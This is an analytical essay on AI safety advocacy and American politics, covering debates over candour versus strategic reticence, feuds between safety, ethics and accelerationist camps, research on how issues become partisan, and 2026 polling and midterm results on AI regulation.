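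Leahy and Alfour reject this in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They think anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. Their main example is the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards, or to pause, as its models become more dangerous. They claim many advocates praised these policies in public but privately thought a sane world would already have stopped AI development. Companies could then tell politicians that only a fringe wanted to stop. Leahy and Alfour think advocates should be honest even if they expect honesty to increase the risk of doom. This is the kind of limit the expected-lives sum lacks, although Weber would have called it an ethic of ultimate ends.

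Many replies accept the call for frankness but reject the accusation. As one commenter observed, a person can campaign for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better, and nobody would call that a lie. Others said they really did oppose a general pause, and that accusing people of bad faith makes it impossible to learn what they think. The charge of lying "for personal gain" is especially weak when the person wants influence to protect everyone. But that defence wouldn't reassure an outsider who can't see the motive, for the reason Ngo gave.

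A more useful distinction is between staying silent and answering falsely. Another commenter, who had interviewed people in AI policy, saw nothing dishonest in campaigning on bioweapons without mentioning AI takeover. It would become a lie if a senator asked directly about takeover and the campaigner gave a lower estimate than they privately held. That seems about right, though a campaigner who never mentions their main worry makes the senator unlikely to ask. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the original essay, expresses disappointment in readers who argued that lies of omission aren't lies.

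Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks candour also works better. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, to make it explicitly about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors. In his view, a bill that mostly required annual reports would look suspicious if its supporters expected everyone to die.

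Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. His newer evidence is the reception of a blunt book about extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But people who dislike a book rarely offer to endorse it, and the members of Congress who praised it in private wouldn't do so in public. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a critic argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares replied that he remembered saying much the same at the time, and had expected the benefit to come from a better public conversation. His advice might therefore have meant another sacrifice for a larger end, giving up California's bill to improve the debate.

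The best-known defence of moderation comes from a policy specialist who posts as tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*. tlevin argues that busy officials judge a proposal by whether its supporters seem credible, so a radical demand can discredit everyone associated with it, while small wins last and make the next request smaller. One example was the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave officials legal authority to collect information. Later governments could extend that authority. President Trump has since rescinded the order, which weakens the example.

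A reply to tlevin also offers some evidence on the other side. Its writer asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They complained about people who wasted their time or didn't understand how government works, and nobody complained about radical ideas. They may have been too polite to complain about radical ideas to someone who held them.

Moderates can also learn more from the people they talk to. According to *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, someone who asks a company for a specific change can see whether it happens, and doesn't have to sound more certain than they are. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one participant recalls sharing much of Leahy and Alfour's anger, then becoming more sympathetic to government insiders after moving to Washington.

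The vaccine experiments showed that honesty can reduce support and still build trust, so neither camp can count on its approach to win votes. But the moderates' approach has a particular danger, because an advocate who says less than they believe to gain influence can always find a reason to wait for a little more before speaking openly. Ngo, who has since left OpenAI, now thinks AI companies captured much of the safety movement, and that its recovery has to start with speaking honestly about them.

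### Making the excuse harder to use

Some fairly ordinary legal devices would limit the problem. The simplest is to identify who would lose from a rule. A bill requiring a release test could come with a published estimate of what large developers, start-ups, and patients waiting for new products would lose, and of the reduction in risk that would justify those losses. If the estimate had to give a range and include the chance that the rule increases risk, it would be much harder to justify everything by citing one large number.

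Compensation makes somebody pay for part of the harm a policy causes. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people harmed by certain vaccines from a fund supported by a small tax on each dose. Nearly everyone benefits from vaccination, so nearly everyone contributes a little to the few it injures. A levy on the largest AI developers could similarly pay for small companies' tests. Money is a weaker remedy for lost privacy, and it cannot compensate a patient who dies waiting.

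Advocates could also say in advance what would make them give up a rule, for example if it cost three times the forecast or if models that passed it kept turning out to be dangerous. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit the rule even if the advocates don't. When Congress expanded surveillance powers in 2001, it set many of them to expire at the end of 2005, but it made most of them permanent in 2006. The power behind the phone-records programme stayed temporary, and its expiry in 2015 forced the vote that ended bulk collection.

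Putting an expiry date on a release test is risky because opponents could end the test by blocking a vote to renew it, possibly just as models became more dangerous. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the test in force for another year whenever it missed the deadline to vote, and by having an outside auditor publish the test's costs and results before each vote.

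## Whether open politics creates or reduces us-versus-them division

Petropoulos expects people to split into hostile camps when advocates ignore the burdens a rule would place on them, so open bargaining should reduce the hostility. Supporters of quiet, expert-led work expect open conflict to cause the split. Both can find examples, partly because "division" can mean two things. It can mean that groups of activists hate each other, as safety advocates and accelerationists often seem to, or that Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides on an issue, which matters far more for passing laws. Either kind can occur without the other, so activists can feud for years while both parties support the same bill.

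### Ethics advocates and safety advocates

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies but thought the letter distracted from harm those companies were already doing.

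*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the grievances on each side. Ethics advocates complained that safety advocates put numbers on catastrophes without evidence, came mostly from elite universities and comfortable backgrounds, and attracted money and official attention that victims of discrimination needed more. Some ethics advocates had suffered professionally for criticising companies that later took up the safety advocates' concerns. Safety advocates complained that their critics answered arguments with insults, comparing their movement to a religion and linking it to eugenics. They also thought that people who dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" hadn't considered what later versions might do.

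Petropoulos's explanation fits part of this. The letter called for a pause but offered nothing to people working on biased hiring tools or police software, who expected to lose attention and funding. But the two groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to escape human control, which no bargain could settle. Their values differed too. Safety advocates tended to think about the largest number of people, including future generations, while ethics advocates prioritized those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

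Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up into two opposing bundles. A researcher who studies biased software then feels obliged to dismiss the risk of extinction, and one who fears extinction feels obliged to play down bias. Sorting also removes "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side about something. Yet both groups wanted binding rules, distrusted companies' promises and supported many of the same proposals.

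Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)*, suggest some remedies: an institution could give each concern its own team, researchers could test disputed claims where possible, and people could speak up when the other side is right. They think the same lessons apply to the quarrel with accelerationists. The advice is sensible but untested, and it works best on people who already want to cooperate.

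The quarrel may also have helped the companies. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety camp, notes that about two-thirds of the meetings European legislators held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks", as many ethics advocates did. The essay suggests that Meta might have wanted to encourage the infighting, but gives no proof. Both groups still supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order.

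The two groups seem to have become less hostile to each other without settling their argument. In 2025, people from both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. This open political fight brought them together, as Petropoulos would hope, but by giving them a common enemy.

### Accelerationists and safety advocates

The investor Marc Andreessen had already called both groups' ideas "the enemy" in an October 2023 manifesto. FAI's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from a think tank that favours technological progress, describes AI policy as "negatively polarizing", with each side increasingly defining itself by its dislike of the other. It says safety advocates obsessed over accelerationist super PACs, while accelerationists fretted about California's SB 53, which it considers mostly harmless and in many ways good. It argues that both were neglecting the defenders of the status quo,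 who usually have more influence on policy than either.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI "czar" and remains an adviser, has been the safety advocates' most prominent opponent. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its rivals.

Sacks's decision to attack safety advocates is odd, because they are more enthusiastic about technology than most of AI's critics, and many other people want to stop automation altogether. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, suggests that safety advocates were less risky to attack because no Republican senator belonged to their movement. Dismissing fears about jobs or children's mental health in the same way would have angered powerful people in Sacks's own party. Leicht also mentions old feuds in Silicon Valley and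 the safety groups' own mistakes. Only Sacks knows his motives, but if Leicht is right, safety advocates would gain more from a few Republican allies than from a gentler tone.

Leicht thought safety advocates should offer a truce to the technology investors and executives allied with Trump, accepting preemption in exchange for frontier safety rules. These investors and executives had money and expertise but could deliver few votes, so Leicht expected them to lose influence as AI became a bigger issue. Populists who disliked AI and understood it less would probably replace them. But both sides of the proposed deal had reasons to wait, since each hoped to beat the other outright.

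The quarrel intensified in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. Sacks said in an interview, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

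But Sacks did have a policy of his own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and preferred product liability to government approval of models. Liability lets people sue a company whose product harms them. Many safety advocates also want stricter liability, so the two sides might have found something to negotiate over if they hadn't been accusing each other of bad faith.

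In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a more detailed plan. It would let the government block risky training and would put what Parekh (2026, *AI*) calls a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its successor. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could do such work. Anthropic already imposed a 14-day wait on itself. Axios reported in December that Sacks again responded by alleging "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

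The charge has some basis. A company that already follows a rule can spend less on complying than its competitors, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws. But a waiting period hurts the leading company most, and Anthropic was among the leaders in late 2026. Good intentions can't refute the charge, for the reason Ngo gave. It would count in Anthropic's favour if the company kept supporting the rule when the rule delayed one of its own models and let a rival catch up.

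None of this divides neatly by party. The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have publicly worried about AI. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, agree on little else but have both called for federal action. Sacks and the safety advocates could remain enemies indefinitely without ordinary Democrats and Republicans having to take sides.

### How an issue becomes partisan

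Voters often take their views from politicians they already trust. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which liberal and conservative students judged a welfare policy that was either generous or strict. When they didn't know the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which version their own party supported, they supported it too, whether it was generous or strict, but said the policy's content had persuaded them.

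Gabriel Lenz found something similar in real elections. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012) he used surveys that questioned the same people several times. Voters seldom moved to the candidate who shared their view on a policy. More often they learned what their preferred candidate thought and adopted that position.

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. They showed people a scientific forecast of global warming with one of two remedies. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it was free-market technology. The remedy made little difference among Democrats. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the danger of violent burglaries when the remedy was looser gun laws, so the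 effect isn't limited to one party. The samples were fairly small, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

Finally, each party tends to oppose what the other adopts. Stephen Nicholson found in experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign that people turned against a policy when they heard that the other party's leader supported it, but their own leader's support hardly moved them. This doesn't match Cohen's result very well, perhaps because Cohen's students knew nothing else about the policy. Frances Lee found that a president's support can drive the parties in Congress apart even on subjects with little ideological content.

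If a Democratic president proposed a federal licence for advanced AI models, Democratic voters would become more supportive of the idea, Republican politicians would have a reason to block it, and Republicans who disliked licensing might start to doubt that the models were dangerous. Safety advocates could cause this division by persuading the president to propose the licence, even if they never insulted anyone.

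### What happened to climate change

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues measured an early part of this change. In autumn 1997 the Clinton administration publicised global warming before a climate conference in Kyoto. Belief in global warming rose from 73 to 87 per cent among strong Democrats, but only from 68 to 69 per cent among strong Republicans. The publicity therefore widened the gap from 5 points to 18, even though Republicans didn't become more sceptical. An advocate who cared only about total support would still have considered the publicity a success.

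Later the two sides did move in opposite directions. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that politicians, especially Democrats, featured in it more and more. Republican scepticism tended to rise after coverage of what Democrats had said, which fits Nicholson's experiments. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the best-known climate campaigner in 2006.

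The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate legislation from 2000 to 2016, and that fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies far outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms. Because the lobbying and the Democrats' campaigning happened in the same years, nobody can say exactly how much of the split each caused.

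Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries in 2018 and found that conservatives in the United States were much more likely than other Americans to doubt climate science. The link between conservatism and doubt was weaker or absent in most of the other countries. It was stronger in countries with high carbon emissions per person, where companies have more to lose from climate policy. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States will be the hardest place to keep it from becoming a partisan issue, because most of the leading AI companies are there.

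### Whether advocates should stick to one cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* objects to AI safety supporters engaging in what it calls "hobby politics", such as sharing opinions on immigration or the Middle East, because each opinion drives away someone who might have supported an AI rule. The essay imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, which would make people wonder whether she really believed in the asteroid. It accepts that AI safety is itself political, since its supporters want governments to control computation, sign treaties and impose liability on rich companies.

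According to the essay, the climate campaigners' appeal should not have been partisan, since everyone needs a habitable planet. But companies that stood to lose money portrayed the issue as left-wing, and campaigners helped them by joining every other progressive cause. The essay recommends that safety organisations avoid almost all political endorsements, that public figures keep their other causes to themselves, and that both recruit supporters in each party. It argues that a neutral message won't protect them if opponents try to make the issue partisan.

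The timing doesn't fit the part about other causes very well. Americans had already split over global warming by 2008, a decade before Greta Thunberg's school strikes and the Green New Deal, a proposal that combined climate policy with jobs and healthcare. Those may have made the split worse, but they couldn't have started it. The history better supports the advice about recruiting both parties.

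Combining causes can also win support. In 2020, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported that Americans liked climate policies more when they were packaged with affordable housing, a higher minimum wage or a job guarantee. But a package can gain support overall and still repel one party, so this finding doesn't entirely answer the essay.

One reader of the essay objected that safety advocates had made a serious mistake by keeping away from the left, whose influence might have made them more suspicious of profit and less willing to join AI companies. The author replied that many people on the left think AI doesn't work, which makes them awkward allies for anyone who thinks it works too well. The author also thought safety advocates needed Republicans because Republicans held power. That argument weakened when Democrats won Congress in November 2026, but a bill still needs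 President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Another reader pointed out that many people in the movement don't see their other causes as separate. If they think AI is dangerous because rival companies and countries can't cooperate, they will naturally have opinions about other failures of cooperation. A third reader doubted that the left-right division was the one to worry about. Voters considering Reform UK were split almost evenly over climate action, and this reader thought AI might instead divide nationalists from internationalists.

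The essay's one-cause rule suits a small expert group better than a coalition. An expert who testifies about testing methods loses little by staying silent on housing. But a group that wants a union's help will eventually have to take a position on jobs, which might count as a second cause.

### Where American voters stood in late 2026

American voters had not split along party lines over AI rules by the autumn of 2026, although Democrats favoured them more strongly. In late September, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", including majorities of both parties.

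In early October, Reuters/Ipsos polled registered voters on stricter government regulation of AI. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll, gives the results by party. The same month, Navigator Research asked people whether they wanted more or less regulation, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
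|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Wants stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Wants more regulation | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Wants limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos | 69% | 43% | 26 points |

These gaps are real. Given AP-NORC's (2026) margins of error for each party, the 22-point gap could be off by about 6 points either way. But on three of the four questions, most Republicans agreed with most Democrats. Even on data centres, the parties differed partly over the remedy. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), Republicans opposed having a data centre in their own community by 52 to 18 per cent. Many evidently didn't want to live near one but didn't want the government to limit construction either.

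The parties' supporters also agreed more on some aims than on others. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans cared more about competing with countries such as China, as they did in the Politico poll, and Democrats cared more about the environment. An advocate could therefore make the same release test sound partisan or nonpartisan by choosing which benefit to mention.

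Polls taken within two weeks of each other disagreed about which party voters trusted on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a tiny lead, within the margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats a week later, though its free summary gives no figure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also found a clear Democratic lead.

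| Poll | What it measured | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Which party voters trust more on AI | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which party can do a better job on AI | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |
| AP-NORC | Which party adults trust to do a better job on AI | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |

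The polls disagree partly because they offered different answers. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and this was the most common answer. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. That can explain why both parties did so much worse with AP-NORC, but not why Quinnipiac gave Democrats a 13-point lead two weeks after AP-NORC had put Republicans slightly ahead. Other possible reasons are that the public argument over AI was changing quickly in September and that pollsters choose their samples differently. It would be unwise to conclude from any one of these polls that the public trusts either party more on AI.

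*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI, and about three in ten trusted neither. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women, so the issue divided voters by sex as well.

In a question that practically invited an ideological answer, Rasmussen asked likely voters whether the government needed to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Sixty-four per cent chose regulation and 26 per cent chose the market, although "free market" is a phrase Republicans usually like.

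Republican voters don't seem to have simply followed Trump on AI. He spent September attacking people who warned about AI, but a few weeks later about six in ten Republicans still wanted more regulation. A third of them told Reuters/Ipsos that his administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Perhaps they hadn't noticed his position, which had also been inconsistent. He opposed a slowdown, but around the start of October he said that several big developers had agreed to follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. The agreement set no penalty for ignoring the principles.

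Older surveys mainly show what opinion used to be. Sophia Hatz and colleagues' surveys of local US officials in 2022 and 2023 found that Democrats supported AI regulation more consistently, although Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats, about half of each, were more concerned than excited about AI. The 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll might mean that the parties have moved apart since then, but the two polls used different questions.

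### Whether quiet work with Biden caused a backlash

Some safety advocates think their own movement provoked whatever Republican opposition exists. Experts worked with Biden's officials on technical measures, several of which Biden included in his executive order. Republicans then promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump later did. These advocates think the quiet expert work made a fairly neutral issue partisan.

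The order is a poor test of quiet work, however, because only the drafting was quiet. Biden signed it at a White House ceremony and presented it as one of his achievements. It also covered much more than dangerous models, including discrimination and workers' rights. The platform's complaint that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" was probably about those provisions, not the tests for biological weapons.

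The Trump administration's treatment of the government's AI safety institute also suggests that the opposition was shallow. In 2025 it renamed the institute but didn't close it, and told it to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. One advocate who met Republican congressional staff that year found them open to reducing catastrophic risks but waiting to learn the administration's position. If the advocate was right, a different signal from Trump might have won their support.

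The experts could have avoided some of this by endorsing only measures with supporters in both parties. An executive order can't have co-sponsors, so they would have had to wait for Congress, which still hadn't passed a law on frontier models three years later. People who thought dangerous AI was close had an understandable reason to take what Biden offered. But they ran the risk Nicholson and Lee describe, and keeping the work quiet couldn't have removed it, because the president's name was on the order.

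### New York's 12th district and the midterms

Open campaigning provoked a different kind of opposition. In 2026 Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan. Two networks spent heavily on the race: Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, against him, and Public First, which supports AI safety, for him. Leicht mentions $19 million for Bores's side alone. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won the primary.

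It is hard to tell what the money achieved. The attacks made Bores better known and started a national discussion of technology companies' election spending, but he still lost. Leicht explains that such contests escalate because once one network endorses a candidate, the other wants that candidate to lose, partly to keep an opponent out of Congress and partly to prove that its own money works. An attack that attracts enough attention can also undo a campaign for a fraction of what the campaign cost.

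This hostility was between camps rather than parties. Bores and Lasher were both Democrats, and both networks support candidates from each party. Leicht reports that congressional leaders began encouraging members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates avoided the subject. The spending therefore seems to have made politicians quieter about AI rather than more partisan. That silence is still bad for anyone who wants a law, and it is hardly the calm that Leicht's advice to avoid salience was meant to produce.

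Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms. According to Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. That is encouraging for safety advocates but easy to overrate, since a good year for Democrats helps any group that backed many of them. If Democrats won 70 per cent of the close races, a group that backed Democrats at random in those races would win about 70 per cent of the time without changing any votes.

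According to a November review by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, focusing mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. But Bores's own survey suggested that most of them probably cared more about other issues.

The result does make industry money look less frightening, which could encourage politicians to speak up. It also changes the risk of partisan conflict, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while Trump remains president, and any AI bill may become a contest over which side gets the credit.

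### Telling bad tactics from bad luck

Some people expect AI to become partisan whatever advocates do, because American voters are already sorted into two parties that disagree about regulation, and politicians look for new issues to attack each other over. If they are right, Bores's donors and Biden's advisers only affected the timing. If tactics matter more, different choices could keep AI rules acceptable to both parties for years.

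In Britain, quiet expert work on AI survived a change of government. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, although it later renamed it the AI Security Institute. So expert work doesn't automatically provoke the other party. But the institute mostly tests models with companies' cooperation and places little burden on them. Labour had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A binding rule would test the consensus more because it would have clear losers.

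British climate policy suggests that such a consensus can last a long time but not forever. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act with only a handful of votes against it, creating an expert committee to recommend limits on emissions. The main parties supported the Act for years, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, at a time when energy bills were high and Reform UK was winning over Conservative voters. This supports the view that division is inevitable once costs become visible. Still, the agreement had lasted 17 years, and most AI safety advocates would gladly accept one that long on a release test.

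An experiment could help separate the explanations in the United States. Suppose researchers described the same release test to large random samples of voters, changing only the sponsors they named. With no sponsors named, 80 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans might support it, a gap of 20 points. If the gap grew to 40 points with only Democratic sponsors (85 and 45 per cent) and disappeared with only Republican ones (70 per cent each), advocates could do a great deal to reduce it by choosing sponsors carefully. If the gap stayed near 20 points whoever sponsored the test, the parties' general attitudes to regulation would be a better explanation.

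In a related 2019 experiment, Michael Macy and colleagues divided thousands of Americans into separate online groups and asked them about unfamiliar issues. In some groups, people could see whether earlier Democrats or Republicans had been more likely to agree. The parties moved apart in those groups, but Democrats in one group could end up supporting a statement that Republicans supported in another, depending on who had answered first. Perhaps AI is likely to divide the parties eventually, but early and partly accidental choices will determine which party supports the rules.

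Companies' interests and politicians' responses to one another complicate real politics, but comparing states may help show how much a sponsor's party affects voters' views of AI rules. Republicans in Utah and Democrats in California have both passed AI laws. If Republican voters come to reject AI rules in California but not in Utah, the sponsors' party probably matters a lot. If they reject them equally in both states soon after AI becomes a major national issue, party probably matters much less.

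The timing of disagreement would also help show what causes it. Jacobson and colleagues found growing disagreement in state lawmaking after 2022, but ChatGPT's release, Biden's order and a surge in public attention all came within about a year of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The next Congress may provide a clearer case. If Republican support for a release test falls only after Trump attacks a particular bill, voters are probably following him. If support starts falling before Trump says anything, while the bill still has prominent Republican sponsors, advocates could hardly blame their choice of allies.
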